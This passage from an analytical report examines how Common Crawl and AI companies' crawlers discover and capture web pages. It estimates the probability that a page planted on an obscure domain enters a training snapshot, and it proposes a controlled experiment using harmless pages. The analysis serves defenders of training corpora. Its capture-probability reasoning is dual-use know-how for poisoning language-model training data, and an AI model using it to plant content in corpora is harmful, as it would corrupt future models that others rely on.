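An older case shows how large the gap between one crawl and a year's crawls can be. Allison (2020), in *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, asked why Common Crawl had so few pages from the site of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He had found 14,505 in the December 2019 index, but the index returns long results in several parts and he had counted only some of them. The full number was 128,406. Nagel then checked all the 2019 crawls and found about 536,000 captures of 361,000 different URLs, nearly three times as many URLs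 as in December alone. (His message says millions, evidently by mistake, since the ten largest hosts in his table add up to 488,000 captures.)

His table also shows how much the rate of revisits varied within one organisation:

| Host | Captures in 2019 | Different URLs (estimate) | Captures per URL |
|---|---|---|---|
| www.jpl.nasa.gov | 76,613 | 33,078 | 2.3 |
| mars.jpl.nasa.gov | 125,470 | 78,038 | 1.6 |
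| podaac.jpl.nasa.gov | 81,746 | 69,361 | 1.2 |
| ssd.jpl.nasa.gov | 73,906 | 73,956 | 1.0 |

CCBot captured the average page on the main website more than twice during the year, but hardly ever captured a page on the last host twice. (The estimate for that host slightly exceeds the number of captures because the counting method is approximate.) A search of a single month would probably have missed a page that CCBot captured on the last host that year. An investigator looking for planted text therefore needs to check every snapshot that a corpus drew on.

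### What goes wrong between the list and the archive

A place on the fetch list does not guarantee a capture. Nagel's slides compare the list for a typical crawl in early 2023 with what CCBot brought back:

| | On the fetch list | Successfully fetched | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| URLs | 4 billion | 3 billion | 25% |
| Hosts | 60 million | 45 million | 25% |
| Domains | 45 million | 35 million | 22% |

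He attributes the losses to server responses other than 200 (the code for success), exclusion by robots.txt, network problems, failures of Common Crawl's own machines, and URLs that the crawler dropped from the list. The slides do not break down the missing billion by cause. Common Crawl plots the share of each fetch status for every crawl in *Statistics of Common Crawl Monthly Archives*.

Common Crawl's main archive keeps only responses with code 200. Since autumn 2016, redirects, errors and 304 responses have gone into a separate dataset. A server returns 304 when a page has not changed, so a page missing from a snapshot for this reason is probably in an earlier one.

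The failures also seem to cluster by site. The average domain on the list had almost 90 URLs, yet 10 million domains, more than a fifth of the total, yielded nothing. If a quarter of all fetches failed at random, even a domain with just two URLs would have only a one in 16 chance of losing both. Unless most of the 10 million had only one URL on the list, something must have affected whole sites, such as a robots.txt rule or a dead server.

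CCBot works through 100 segments in 14 days, or one roughly every three and a half hours. To save repeated lookups, it keeps up to 100–200 URLs from a host together in one segment. CCBot may therefore make all its visits to a 50-page site within a few hours, and an outage during that time could keep the whole site out of the month's snapshot.

Common Crawl also rents cheap servers that can shut down without warning. Each segment has 40 partitions averaging a million URLs, and a single task fetches each partition. When a machine fails, pages on many unrelated sites can go missing together.

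A site's distance from the crawler and its download speed also affect what Common Crawl fetches. CCBot runs from a data centre in Northern Virginia, and Nagel notes that shorter fetch times favour sites hosted nearby. His slides show that downloading 100 KiB took 0.65 seconds on average from .us sites and 1.84 seconds from .cn sites. CCBot also slows down when a server returns errors or instructions to send fewer requests.

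After a temporary failure, Nutch normally leaves the URL eligible for fetching and counts the failed attempt. By default, after three such attempts it marks the page "gone" and ignores it for a long period, such as 180 days. It treats pages that robots.txt forbids the same way. Common Crawl may not use these default settings. If it does, a site that lifts its block on CCBot could wait months before the crawler tries some of its pages again.

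CCBot occasionally captures a page twice in the same crawl. Each URL appears only once on the fetch list, but another URL may redirect to the same page, and the crawler checks for such duplicates only within a segment. Nagel told Stegrell in 2023 that about 0.5% of captures repeated a URL in this way. In a crawl of 3 billion pages, that is about 15 million extra captures.

### What a capture leaves out

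CCBot stops downloading a file once it reaches a size limit, partly because some addresses, such as those of radio streams, send data endlessly. An erratum on Common Crawl's July 2026 post gives the limit as 1 MiB before March 2025 and 5 MiB since. Any text past the limit is missing from the capture.

The limit rarely matters for ordinary web pages. In Nagel's slides, average page size ranges from 63 KiB for .cn to 176 KiB for .ar, far below even the old limit. But Nagel told Allison in 2020 that about 25% of Common Crawl's PDFs were truncated. The higher limit should have reduced that share, though Common Crawl gives no newer figure. The URL index marks truncated captures, so corpus builders can identify them.

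Common Crawl captures few PDFs. Allison counted seven from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the December 2019 index, while Google claimed to know of 51,000. Replying to Julius in *List of 1,000 websites* (2022), Nagel confirmed that the crawler "clearly favors HTML" over other formats.

A capture also lacks images, style sheets and any text that a script would have loaded. Allison suspected scripts were why so much of the laboratory's site was missing. His own team had needed a full browser to crawl it. Another mailing list member thought scripts might contribute but were unlikely to be the main cause, and Nagel pointed to the limits on each host and domain.

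Some sites return different text to different visitors. CCBot requests English pages by default and connects from the United States, so a multilingual site may send it the English version or redirect it to an English section. A reader in another country could see planted text that the capture does not contain, so an investigator would need to check the stored version rather than the live page.

### From publication to first capture

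Several things must happen before Common Crawl first captures a page on a new domain, and it controls only some of them. Its crawler, CCBot, first has to discover the domain. CCBot reads any sitemap that a site announces in its robots.txt file, but it has to know about the site before it can read that file. In a reply to *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Nagel said in January 2022 that sitemaps supplied URLs from about 12 million domains, while CCBot crawled more than 30 million. Many domains must therefore depend on links. Links labelled "nofollow" don't help, because CCBot honours the label and disregards them.

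Nutch adds another delay because it crawls in batches, as Common Crawl explained when it adopted the software. CCBot can't fetch a link it finds in one batch until the next. The small side crawl before each main crawl shortens this delay for some URLs.

Suppose the main crawls run from 5 to 18 March and from 5 to 18 April. Someone publishes a page on a new domain on 1 March, and another site links to it on 3 March. These dates are invented, but the crawl lengths match the slides.

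If the side crawl finds the link on 4 March and the URL passes every selection step, CCBot can capture the page between 5 and 18 March, within three weeks of publication. If CCBot first sees the link during the March crawl, it can't capture the page until April, five to seven weeks after publication. If CCBot is not due to revisit the linking page until June, it may not find the link until then, and may not capture the new page until July.

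At every step, the page can also fail to get through and have to wait for another crawl.

| Step | What Common Crawl or Nagel has documented | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the page appears where CCBot can see it | The side crawl starts from 40 million homepages, and the main crawl covers billions of pages | How long this takes for a typical new domain |
| CCBot fetches the linking page | A crawl takes about two weeks and happens about once a month | When CCBot will next visit that particular page |
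| The URL enters the CrawlDb | Common Crawl adds URLs before each crawl, but samples fewer than one in six of those linked from the previous one | The chance for a URL on a domain that the crawler has never seen |
| The URL enters the fetch list | New URLs get a bonus, and a threshold and the domain's limit apply | The size of the bonus and the threshold |
| CCBot captures the page | About three in four listed URLs succeeded in early 2023 | The success rate for new domains |

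The documentation therefore supports a minimum of a few days but no maximum. An average can't be calculated from it either, because several of the chances are unknown.

Common Crawl has run a dedicated news crawler since 2016 because a monthly schedule doesn't suit news. The crawler follows news feeds and sitemaps, picks up links without waiting for the next batch, and continuously releases its captures in a separate dataset. A corpus built only from the monthly snapshots does not include these captures.

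The uncertainty also makes it hard to date a planted page from the archive. The first capture shows the page was online by that day, but it could have appeared a few days or more than a year earlier.

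## What share of pages a snapshot captures

The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages. That could be a large share of the web or almost none of it, depending on which pages are counted in the total.

### Five possible denominators

A snapshot captures close to 0% of all the URLs that exist. When Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list how much of the open web the archive covers, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Servers now create most pages on request, using cookies, the visitor's country and parameters in the URL, so the number of possible pages has no limit. For example, an online calendar in which every month links to the next can produce more URLs than any crawler could fetch. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied that the web is "fractally infinite" and that crawling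 too aggressively leads to endless unhelpful content.

A Common Crawl engineer told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that the archive contained a "very, very small" share of existing URLs. The same is true of every crawler, so this share is little help in judging the risk from planted pages.

A second possible denominator is the number of URLs that CCBot has seen as links. Nagel's early 2023 figures of 3 billion captures and more than 25 billion linked URLs give a ratio of at most 12%. This is only a rough guide to the share of distinct live pages captured. That share could be higher, because many of the linked URLs are dead or are variants of the same page with different optional parameters, but the 25 billion also omit any URL linked only from pages that CCBot did not capture, which could make it lower. The ratio also describes a single crawl. A corpus built from many snapshots can draw on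 far more pages than any one of them holds, since Common Crawl made 240 billion captures of 70 billion different URLs between 2008 and early 2023.

Counting domains gives higher percentages. In August 2026 CCBot captured pages from 33.1 million registered domains, about 28% of the 119.7 million in Common Crawl's web graph for June to August. The three crawls from those months captured pages from at most 99.9 million domains, even assuming no overlap, so many domains in the graph must be there only because other pages link to them. If there are about 300 million registered domains, the figure given on the mailing list, the August crawl reached about 11% of them.

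A snapshot can capture anywhere from none to all of a site's pages. CCBot could capture every page of a small personal site, but it captured only a few hundred thousand pages from YouTube, which Nagel, in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, called a "ridiculously small fraction" of that site. Common Crawl suggests estimating a site's coverage by comparing the captured pages with the site's sitemap, but notes that only some sites have sitemaps, and only some of those are accurate. If a sitemap lists 10,000 pages, of which 1,200 are in the latest snapshot and 4,000 are in at least one snapshot from the past year, coverage is 12% for the latest snapshot and 40% for the year.

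For planted pages, the most relevant denominator is the number of newly published pages. Nobody has a count of those, and Common Crawl's monthly figures can't substitute for one.

### Crawl size, new URLs and overlap

Common Crawl announces how many URLs in each snapshot CCBot had never visited before. The table's rows for October, February and May come from Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The other rows come from the April and July announcements by Common Crawl, the June announcement by Foppiano and colleagues, and the August announcement by Paris and colleagues.

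| Crawl | Pages (billions) | New URLs (millions) | New URLs as a share of pages | Registered domains (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.61 | 747 | 29% | 38.5 |
| February 2026 | 2.1 | 626 | 30% | 37.1 |
| April 2026 | 2.19 | 660.5 | 30% | 35.4 |
| May 2026 | 2.16 | 668 | 31% | 33.9 |
| June 2026 | 2.10 | 479 | 23% | 33.6 |
| July 2026 | 2.14 | 603 | 28% | 33.2 |
| August 2026 | 2.14 | about 700 | about 33% | 33.1 |

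The number of domains fell by 14% between October and August. The number of pages fell by 18%, and nearly all of that drop had happened by December, when the snapshot held 2.16 billion pages.

A new URL may lead to a page that has been online for ten years but that CCBot hadn't fetched before. Even if all 700 million new URLs in August led to pages published that month, the share of new pages captured would still be unknown. It would be 10% if the web had gained 7 billion pages that month and 1% if it had gained 70 billion.

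The count of new URLs also depends on how Common Crawl schedules its visits. From May to June, the number of new URLs fell by 28%, while the number of pages fell by less than 3%. The supply of unvisited pages is unlikely to have shrunk that much in a month. Common Crawl says the size of its crawls varies with the supply of starting URLs, its policy on revisits and operating problems, and any of these could also affect the mix of old and new URLs.

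Publication dates would help, but most pages lack them. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a study of AI-written text that drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. About 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl had a publication date in their HTML, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web. Even with a date for every page, researchers could calculate how much of a snapshot is recent but not how many recent pages CCBot missed.

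Another published measure is the overlap between crawls. Common Crawl calculates it as Jaccard similarity, the number of URLs in both crawls divided by the number in at least one. If two crawls of 2 billion URLs have 1 billion in common, their Jaccard similarity is one third, although half of each crawl's URLs also appear in the other.

At most 67% of the URLs in the August snapshot could also be in the July snapshot, because about 0.7 billion of August's 2.14 billion URLs had not appeared in any earlier crawl. An overlap of that size, 1.44 billion URLs, would give a Jaccard similarity of about 0.51. The real value must be lower if CCBot had last captured some of the revisited pages before July.

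Snapshots overlap much less in content. Common Crawl compares digests, short codes calculated from the exact content of each capture, and finds overlaps of about 1%, which is also about the size of the error in its estimates. Changing a single character on a page gives it a new digest, so a planted paragraph could appear in two snapshots and not be counted as overlap if anything else on its page had changed. CCBot also returns less often to unchanged pages, which would keep the measured overlap low.

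### Estimating coverage from repeated crawls

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) applies to web crawls a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If ecologists mark 100 fish, and a later catch of 100 includes 20 marked ones, each catch is probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish. The method works only if marked fish are as easy to catch as the others.

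Their model treats the web as an urn containing N URLs that the crawler could reach. Each crawl draws M of them at random, so its coverage is c = M/N. Between one crawl and the next, a share α of the URLs survives and new ones replace the rest, which keeps N constant. A URL from one crawl appears again t crawls later if it survives t rounds of replacement and the crawler draws it again:

expected overlap after t crawls = c × α^t

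Suppose each crawl captures 400 URLs at random from a pool that holds 1,000 each time, and 90% of URLs survive from one crawl to the next. Of the first 400 URLs, 360 are still there for the second crawl, which captures 40% of them, or 144. That is an overlap of 36% with the first crawl. Five crawls after the first, the overlap with it is 0.4 × 0.9⁵, or about 24%.

A researcher who knew only the overlaps could recover both α and c. Plotted against the gap on a logarithmic scale, the overlaps form a straight line whose slope gives α. Extending the line back to a gap of zero gives c, because two independent random draws from the same urn at the same moment would overlap by exactly the coverage.

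Paris and colleagues used the German Academic Web, an archive of 15 roughly half-yearly crawls from December 2013 to December 2021. Each crawl started from about 150 university sites, followed links outwards and stopped after about 100 million records. The line fitted the overlaps well (R² = 0.95) and gave a coverage of 0.46, with 73% of URLs surviving each year. That survival rate implies a half-life of 2.2 years, close to the two years that an earlier study found for web pages.

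The 46% is a share of the URLs that this crawler could have reached under its own rules. If every record is a different URL, that population is about 217 million URLs. The estimated coverage rose over the years, which could mean that the crawler improved or that the population shrank.

The assumption of random draws is harder to defend. If a crawler fetched the same 100 million pages every time from an unchanging web of a billion, its crawls would overlap completely, and the method would give 100% coverage instead of the true 10%. Paris and colleagues look for this kind of bias in departures from the fitted line. But a bias of the same strength at every time gap would raise the whole line, and they would mistake it for higher coverage.

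In 1998 Steve Lawrence and C. Lee Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines. They noted that this method gives too low an estimate because search engines tend to find the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, and its estimate was about 2.5 times as large. An estimate of coverage that ignores these differences would be too high by the same factor.

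The error can also go the other way with CCBot, which delays its return to unchanged pages. Two consecutive crawls may therefore share fewer URLs than random draws would. This makes the method difficult to apply to individual pages in Common Crawl.

### A permanent core and a changing shell

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* also tests the simple model against the discovery curve, the total number of different URLs found as more crawls are combined. In the example above, the first crawl finds 400 URLs and the second adds 256 new ones, for a total of 656. If the urn contains a single uniform population, the values of α and c that fit the overlaps should also fit this curve.

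The two measurements gave different results on 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025, with domains counted instead of URLs. The overlaps implied a high survival rate and moderate coverage, while the discovery curve implied lower values for both. Overlaps depend mostly on domains that keep coming back, while the discovery curve depends mostly on domains that appear briefly and vanish.

The paper therefore divides the urn in two. A core, making up a share κ of the population, never disappears, and every crawl captures all of it. The remaining shell has its own survival rate and coverage. The overlap now falls towards a fixed level instead of zero, and the paper gives it as:

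overlap after t crawls = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t

The paper's own definitions, however, imply a fixed level slightly higher than κ. In a population of 1,000 domains with a core of 400, a crawl that captures 78% of the other 600 contains 400 core domains and 468 from the shell. The core domains reappear in every later crawl, and they make up 46% of this one, not 40%. The paper calls this larger share μ and uses it correctly in the formula for the discovery curve, but the overlap formula should also use μ instead of κ. If the level fitted to Common Crawl's overlaps was 0.4, the core would be about 0.34 of the population. The correction doesn't affect the argument for a core, but it is a reason to treat the result as approximate.

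| Archive | What the model counts | Period | Core | Coverage | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, July 2026 paper | Domains | 2020–2025 | about 0.4 | about 0.78, apparently for the shell | Not stated as a number |
| German Academic Web, March 2026 paper | URLs | 2013–2021 | No core in the model | 0.46 | 0.73 a year |
| German Academic Web, July 2026 paper | URLs | 2013–2019 | about 0.06 | about 0.51 | about 0.62 |

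The two results for the German archive agree better than they seem to. The July paper defines survival per crawl, with two crawls a year, but its survival rate of 0.62 makes more sense as an annual rate. With 0.62 as the annual rate, the two-part model predicts a 17% overlap after three years and the simple model 18%. If 0.62 were the rate for each half-year, the prediction would be 9%.

The 0.78 applies to domains, so it does not mean that Common Crawl captures 78% of web pages. A domain counts as captured if the snapshot contains even one page from it, so a single YouTube page is enough for all of YouTube to count. The average domain in the August 2026 snapshot contributed 65 pages, and the model does not estimate how many of a domain's pages the snapshot missed.

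The 78% figure is also not a share of all domains. Adding the core to the captured part of the shell gives a total coverage of 0.87. In early 2023 CCBot captured pages from 35 million domains, so the urn would have contained about 40 million. That is close to the 45 million on the fetch list at the time, and far below the number of registered domains. The model seems to measure how fully CCBot samples the domains that Common Crawl's rules already favour, and the urn excludes obscure domains that never get onto a fetch list.

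Dividing the population in two didn't fully solve the problem either. The two measurements still gave different values for the shell's coverage, which the authors take as a sign that the shell is itself a mixture. They propose letting the values vary with a domain's rank, but leave that for later work.

### The chance that a page is ever captured

Coverage in a single crawl understates a planted page's chance of entering a snapshot, because the page needs to be captured only once before it disappears. The urn model gives a formula for that chance.

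Call this chance P. The first crawl captures the page with probability c. If it misses the page, with probability 1 − c, the page survives until the next crawl with probability α and is then in the same position as before. This gives:

P = c + (1 − c) × α × P

Solving for P gives:

P = c / (1 − α(1 − c))

For a limited number of crawls n, the chance is:

P(n) = P × (1 − (α(1 − c))^n)

With invented values of c = 0.1 and α = 0.95 per crawl, P is 0.1/0.145, or 0.69.

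| Number of crawls | Chance of at least one capture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 0.69 |

A crawler that covers a tenth of its population each month could still capture more than half of new pages within a year. If no pages ever disappeared, it would capture 72% of them in those 12 crawls. With these values, the average page is online for 20 crawls and the crawler captures it twice, but the crawler misses 31% of pages entirely.

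The monthly counts of new URLs can't determine the real values of coverage (c) and survival (α). According to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, the share of new URLs in each crawl should settle at (1 − α)/(1 − α(1 − c)). A share of 30%, typical of the 2026 crawls, fits 12% coverage with 95% survival as well as it fits 58% coverage with 80% survival.

### Why a low-ranked domain should do worse

The 0.69 figure assumes that every page has the same chance of being captured in every crawl, but Common Crawl's selection rules deliberately favour pages on high-ranked domains.

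Suppose that half of all pages have a 19% chance of capture in each crawl and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, and survival is still 95%. The long-run chance of capture is 0.82 for the first group and 0.17 for the second, so the average falls from 0.69 to 0.50. Within 12 crawls, the second group's chance is only 0.09. Shifting coverage towards one group raises its long-run chance by less than it lowers the other's, because most of the favoured pages would have been captured anyway.

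In the model, every new page also enters the urn immediately. In practice, a crawler may take months to find a page on an obscure domain, or may never find it. If a page takes three crawls to find, and 95% of pages survive each interval, 86% will still be online by then. The 0.69 would fall to 0.59 even if the page's chances were average from that point on.

CCBot gives a bonus to unfetched URLs and delays revisits, which leaves more room for first captures of pages it has already discovered. An estimate based on how often URLs reappear could be too low for these first captures. The bonus and the delayed revisits don't help pages that CCBot hasn't discovered. Low-ranked domains should still be at a disadvantage overall, but the size of that disadvantage is an open question.

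### A direct test with harmless pages

None of the studies described so far published new pages and counted how many a snapshot captured. Such an experiment would avoid the main weakness of the urn model, because the researchers would know how many pages they had published and when.

The pages should contain accurate, harmless text, with a distinctive sentence on each so that researchers can find it in the archive. They should go on real sites whose owners have agreed to take part. Researchers can't assign a domain's rank at random, but they can recruit sites from several rank bands, including a group of newly registered domains that have no rank yet. Within each site, they can randomise the two things they do control: whether another page links to the test page, and whether the sitemap lists it. This gives four versions:

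| | Listed in the sitemap | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Linked from another page | Version A | Version B |
| Not linked | Version C | Version D |

Putting all four versions on every site lets researchers compare pages with the same owner, server and rank. The crawler should almost never capture version D. If it often does, it must be finding URLs in some way the experimenters missed, such as an automatic list of recent posts. The test pages must not link to one another, because a crawler that captured one could then find the rest.

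The number of sites matters more than the number of pages, because pages on the same site tend to be captured or missed together. Suppose CCBot captures 10% of the test pages and the correlation between pages on the same site is 0.5. With 20 pages on each of 200 sites, the 4,000 pages would give about as much information as 381 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Spreading the same 4,000 pages over 1,000 sites would halve the margin to about 1.5 points.

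In the lowest bands, captures may be so rare that researchers find none, but that result would still limit how high the true capture rate could plausibly be. If 200 sites in a band each had one page of each version and CCBot captured no version A pages, the true rate for version A pages would probably be below 1.5%.

Keeping the pages online and unchanged for at least a year would also test the urn model. If every page has the same 10% chance, each crawl should capture about 10% of the pages not yet captured. In the mixed example, with chances of 19% and 1%, that rate would start at 10% and fall to about 3% by the twelfth crawl, because most of the pages with a 19% chance would already have been captured. Such a decline would be direct evidence that the average misrepresents obscure pages.

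Server logs would explain many of the failures. CCBot identifies itself when it requests a page, so researchers can use the logs to distinguish pages it never requested from those it tried and failed to fetch. Common Crawl's separate datasets of error responses and robots.txt files provide a second check. When a page was captured, researchers should check that the stored copy contains the distinctive sentence.

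Combining the bands into one coverage figure would require knowing how many new pages the web gains in each band, and that denominator is unknown. Separate rates for each band would be more useful to someone protecting a corpus. The researchers could publish those rates as broad ranges, which would be enough to estimate the risk without revealing which sites give a planted page the best chance of being captured.

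## How AI companies' own crawlers choose pages

The coverage estimates for Common Crawl don't apply to the AI companies' own crawlers. The companies publish their crawlers' names and purposes so that site owners can recognise them, but they disclose far less about how the crawlers find pages or which pages they fetch first.

### Training, search and user requests

AI companies fetch web pages for three main purposes, and several companies use a different user agent for each. A training crawler collects text for future models. A search crawler builds an index that a chatbot can retrieve pages from while it answers. A user-triggered fetcher requests a page when someone asks a question or supplies a link, so its choice of pages depends on what users want.

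OpenAI uses GPTBot to crawl content that may be used to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. OAI-SearchBot finds sites for ChatGPT's search features, and ChatGPT-User visits pages in response to users' questions. Anthropic divides the same three tasks among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, lists all six in matching categories in its *Bot reference*.

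Other companies' crawlers are harder to classify. Meta says it uses Meta-ExternalAgent to train foundation models and to improve its products by "indexing content directly". Amazon uses Amazonbot to improve its products and services, and may also train AI models on what it collects.

| Company | Training | Search | Users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
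| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent (also indexing) | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher |
| Amazon | Amazonbot (also general product use) | Amzn-SearchBot | Amzn-User |

Crawlers' names and purposes change. According to Fortune (2024), Meta disclosed Meta-ExternalAgent in late July 2024 only by adding a tab to a website for developers. A spokesperson said Meta had for years run a crawler under another name, Facebook External Hit, for different purposes, including link previews. Older server logs may therefore contain no visits from Meta-ExternalAgent even if Meta was already collecting text for training.

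In December 2025, OpenAI removed the wording about training from its description of its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, as PPC Land reported. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI now says it may use the results of one crawl for both training and search, to avoid fetching everything twice. A page on such a site could therefore become a candidate for training without a visit from GPTBot. If the site allows only OAI-SearchBot, the pages that crawler fetches should be used only for search.

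It is less clear whether OpenAI trains on pages fetched by ChatGPT-User. OpenAI states that it doesn't train foundation models on data from OAI-AdsBot, a fourth agent that checks the landing pages of ads, but it makes no such statement about ChatGPT-User. OpenAI might not train on those pages, but the label "user-triggered" alone doesn't rule it out.

### Google-Extended is a permission label

Google crawls with its existing user agents and uses the Google-Extended rule in robots.txt only "in a control capacity", to decide what it may do with the text. Site owners write the rule just as they write one for GPTBot, but no crawler makes requests under the name Google-Extended.

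If a site allows Googlebot, Google's search crawler, but disallows Google-Extended, Googlebot will keep fetching the site's pages for Google Search, but Google should leave their text out of training for its Gemini models. Googlebot's visits need not change if the owner later removes the rule. The server log can therefore look the same in both cases, so outsiders can't use it to measure how much training text Google collects.

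Google announced the label in *An update on web publisher controls*, when its chatbot was still called Bard. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (November 2026) says the label now controls both the training of future Gemini models and "grounding" in the Gemini apps and on Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. Grounding means giving the model content from the search index as it answers. Google has a separate control for AI features within Search, and says that separate control has no effect on training.

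Google's user agents are a poor guide to why a page was crawled for another reason. Google's crawling infrastructure serves many products, including Search, Shopping, News and Gemini, according to its *Changelog*. Product teams can also use a generic crawler, GoogleOther, for tasks such as one-off research crawls. Google sorts its programs into common crawlers, special-case crawlers and user-triggered fetchers by how each visit comes about, and none of these categories is reserved for training.

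Apple took a similar approach in 2024 with Applebot-Extended, a label that controls whether pages fetched by its search crawler, Applebot, can be used for training. In October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced plans to support a single robots.txt label for AI training, based on a draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Like Applebot-Extended, it would control training but not crawling.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic leave out

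OpenAI documents GPTBot's purpose, its user-agent string and the network addresses from which it makes requests. Its overview leaves out most of what someone would need to estimate a page's chance of capture:

- whether GPTBot discovers URLs through links, sitemaps, bought lists or some other source
- how long it waits before it returns to a page
- whether it favours some sites, or limits how many pages it takes from each
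- whether it runs JavaScript

Anthropic leaves the same questions open for ClaudeBot but does describe its pace. The company aims to be "thoughtful about how quickly we crawl the same domains" and supports Crawl-delay, a line in robots.txt that sets a minimum wait between requests. By convention the unit is seconds, so a delay of 1 allows at most 86,400 requests a day and a delay of 10 allows 8,640, though ClaudeBot might make far fewer or none.

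The few waiting times that companies publish are for changes to a site's robots.txt file. OpenAI says its search results can take about 24 hours to reflect a change, and Meta and Amazon also give figures of about a day. These figures don't show how often crawlers revisit pages, since a company could reread robots.txt every day and still not revisit a page for a year.

A crawler's user-agent string doesn't reliably show whether it runs JavaScript, because the operator can put anything in the string. OAI-SearchBot's string includes a Chrome version number and GPTBot's doesn't, but this is weak evidence that only OAI-SearchBot runs scripts. A site owner can get better evidence from a page whose script requests a second, harmless file. A crawler that requests this file probably ran the script, while one that requests only the page and the script may have downloaded the code without running it.

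Google publishes more about file-size limits and crawling locations than OpenAI and Anthropic, which give neither for their training crawlers. By default, Google's crawlers read the first 15 MB of a file, though some may have lower limits, such as 2 MB for Googlebot. They run from data centres around the world, and if a site appears to block requests from the United States, Google may try from another country. Common Crawl's CCBot works from Virginia and stops reading a file at 5 MiB. Google and Common Crawl could therefore capture different text from a file that is long or varies by country.

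We can't infer these missing details from Common Crawl's rules. GPTBot may read sitemaps and set a budget for each domain, as CCBot does, or it may work differently. An obscure site's low chance of entering a Common Crawl snapshot is therefore weak evidence about whether GPTBot will crawl it.

### What server logs can show

A server log typically records the time of each request, the path, the visitor's network address and the user agent the visitor gave, so it can provide some of the information that companies leave out. Logs pooled across many sites can also show how active a crawler is.

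Cloudflare found that by mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every human visitor that Anthropic referred to a website. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, cite this ratio as a sign that crawling no longer brings publishers enough traffic. They report that Cloudflare carries more than 16% of global internet traffic, so the ratio is based on a very large number of requests, though not on a random sample of websites.

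The ratio alone is a poor measure of crawling because it also depends on how many visitors Anthropic's products refer. At this ratio, 73 million fetches would correspond to 1,000 referred visitors. If the products referred 2,000 visitors instead, the ratio would halve even if the crawler fetched the same number of pages. It also doesn't separate first visits from repeat visits, or new sites from old ones. Someone assessing planted pages needs those details more than the total number of fetches.

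To measure how soon a training crawler reaches new sites, researchers need to know when each site launched and to count the sites that the crawler never visits. In an invented example, researchers launch ten sites, and GPTBot reaches four of them after 2, 3, 5 and 8 days but none of the others within 60 days. The average delay for the four is 4.5 days, but that leaves out the six unvisited sites, and the median delay for all ten is more than 60 days. Anecdotes about crawlers finding a site within minutes are biased in the same way, because owners are less likely to report that no crawler came.

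The experiment with harmless pages proposed for CCBot could also collect this information. Researchers would record each user agent separately and note whether it requested only robots.txt and the homepage or deeper pages as well. They would need the paths because a crawler can visit a site every day without ever requesting the page in question. The time between requests for the same path would give a revisit interval.

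A crawler's operator could learn of a new site from public certificate logs. A site needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the organisations that issue certificates generally record them in these logs, along with the host names they cover. Anyone who monitors the logs can see a new host name before any page links to it. If a crawler arrives seconds after the certificate appears in a log, its operator may well have found the site there, although a shared link or a feed of new domain names could also explain the visit.

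Whether such a report concerns training or search depends on the user agent in the server log. A visit from OAI-SearchBot is evidence about OpenAI's search crawler, but it does not show that GPTBot finds sites in the same way. This matters less on a site that allows both crawlers, because OpenAI may reuse a search crawl for training. A certificate reveals only a host name, so the crawler still needs a link, a sitemap or some other source to find pages deeper in the site.

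### Why a visit does not show inclusion

Any program can send requests under the name GPTBot. A site owner can check whether a visitor is genuine, because OpenAI publishes GPTBot's network addresses and Google's crawlers can also be recognised by their host names. Without that check, a count of visits may include unrelated scrapers.

Not all genuine crawler visits collect page text. Many are requests for robots.txt, and OpenAI may add a marker to the user agent for these requests so that site owners can count them separately. Others end in errors or repeat earlier fetches.

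A site's log can show many crawler requests even when the crawler fetched only a small amount of text. As an invented example, suppose a log lists 1,000 requests from GPTBot in one month. If 80 came from addresses outside OpenAI's published ranges, the other 920 are probably genuine. Of those, 220 were for robots.txt and 100 ended in errors or redirects, which leaves 600 successful page fetches. If GPTBot fetched each page two or three times, those 600 fetches might cover only 240 different pages.

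A site's server log records the response sent to a crawler, but it doesn't show whether the company stored the text. Much of what companies store never reaches a model. According to PPC Land, OpenAI said when it launched GPTBot that it filtered out paywalled sources, sources known to gather personal information and text that broke its policies. Anthropic says only that the content ClaudeBot collects "could potentially contribute" to training.

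A company may also have a page even if the site's log shows no visits from its crawler. It might have captured the page before the log began, reused a search crawl or obtained a copy from Common Crawl. Blocking ClaudeBot signals only that Anthropic should exclude the site's future material from training, so earlier captures may remain in use.

### Choosing pages by their predicted training value

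Corpus builders often discard more than 90% of their raw web data, so *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, February 2025) proposes a crawler of the same name that looks for useful training text from the start. It ranks pages by their predicted value in pretraining instead of by links. Yu, Liu and Xiong tested it in a simulation, and it should not be read as a description of GPTBot or any other company's crawler.

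The method works in rounds:

1. The crawler fetches a set of starting pages and collects the links on them.
2. It fetches every linked page that it hasn't seen before, and a classifier scores the text.
3. It places these pages in a queue, with the highest scores first.
4. It takes the best pages from the queue, adds them to the training set and collects their links.
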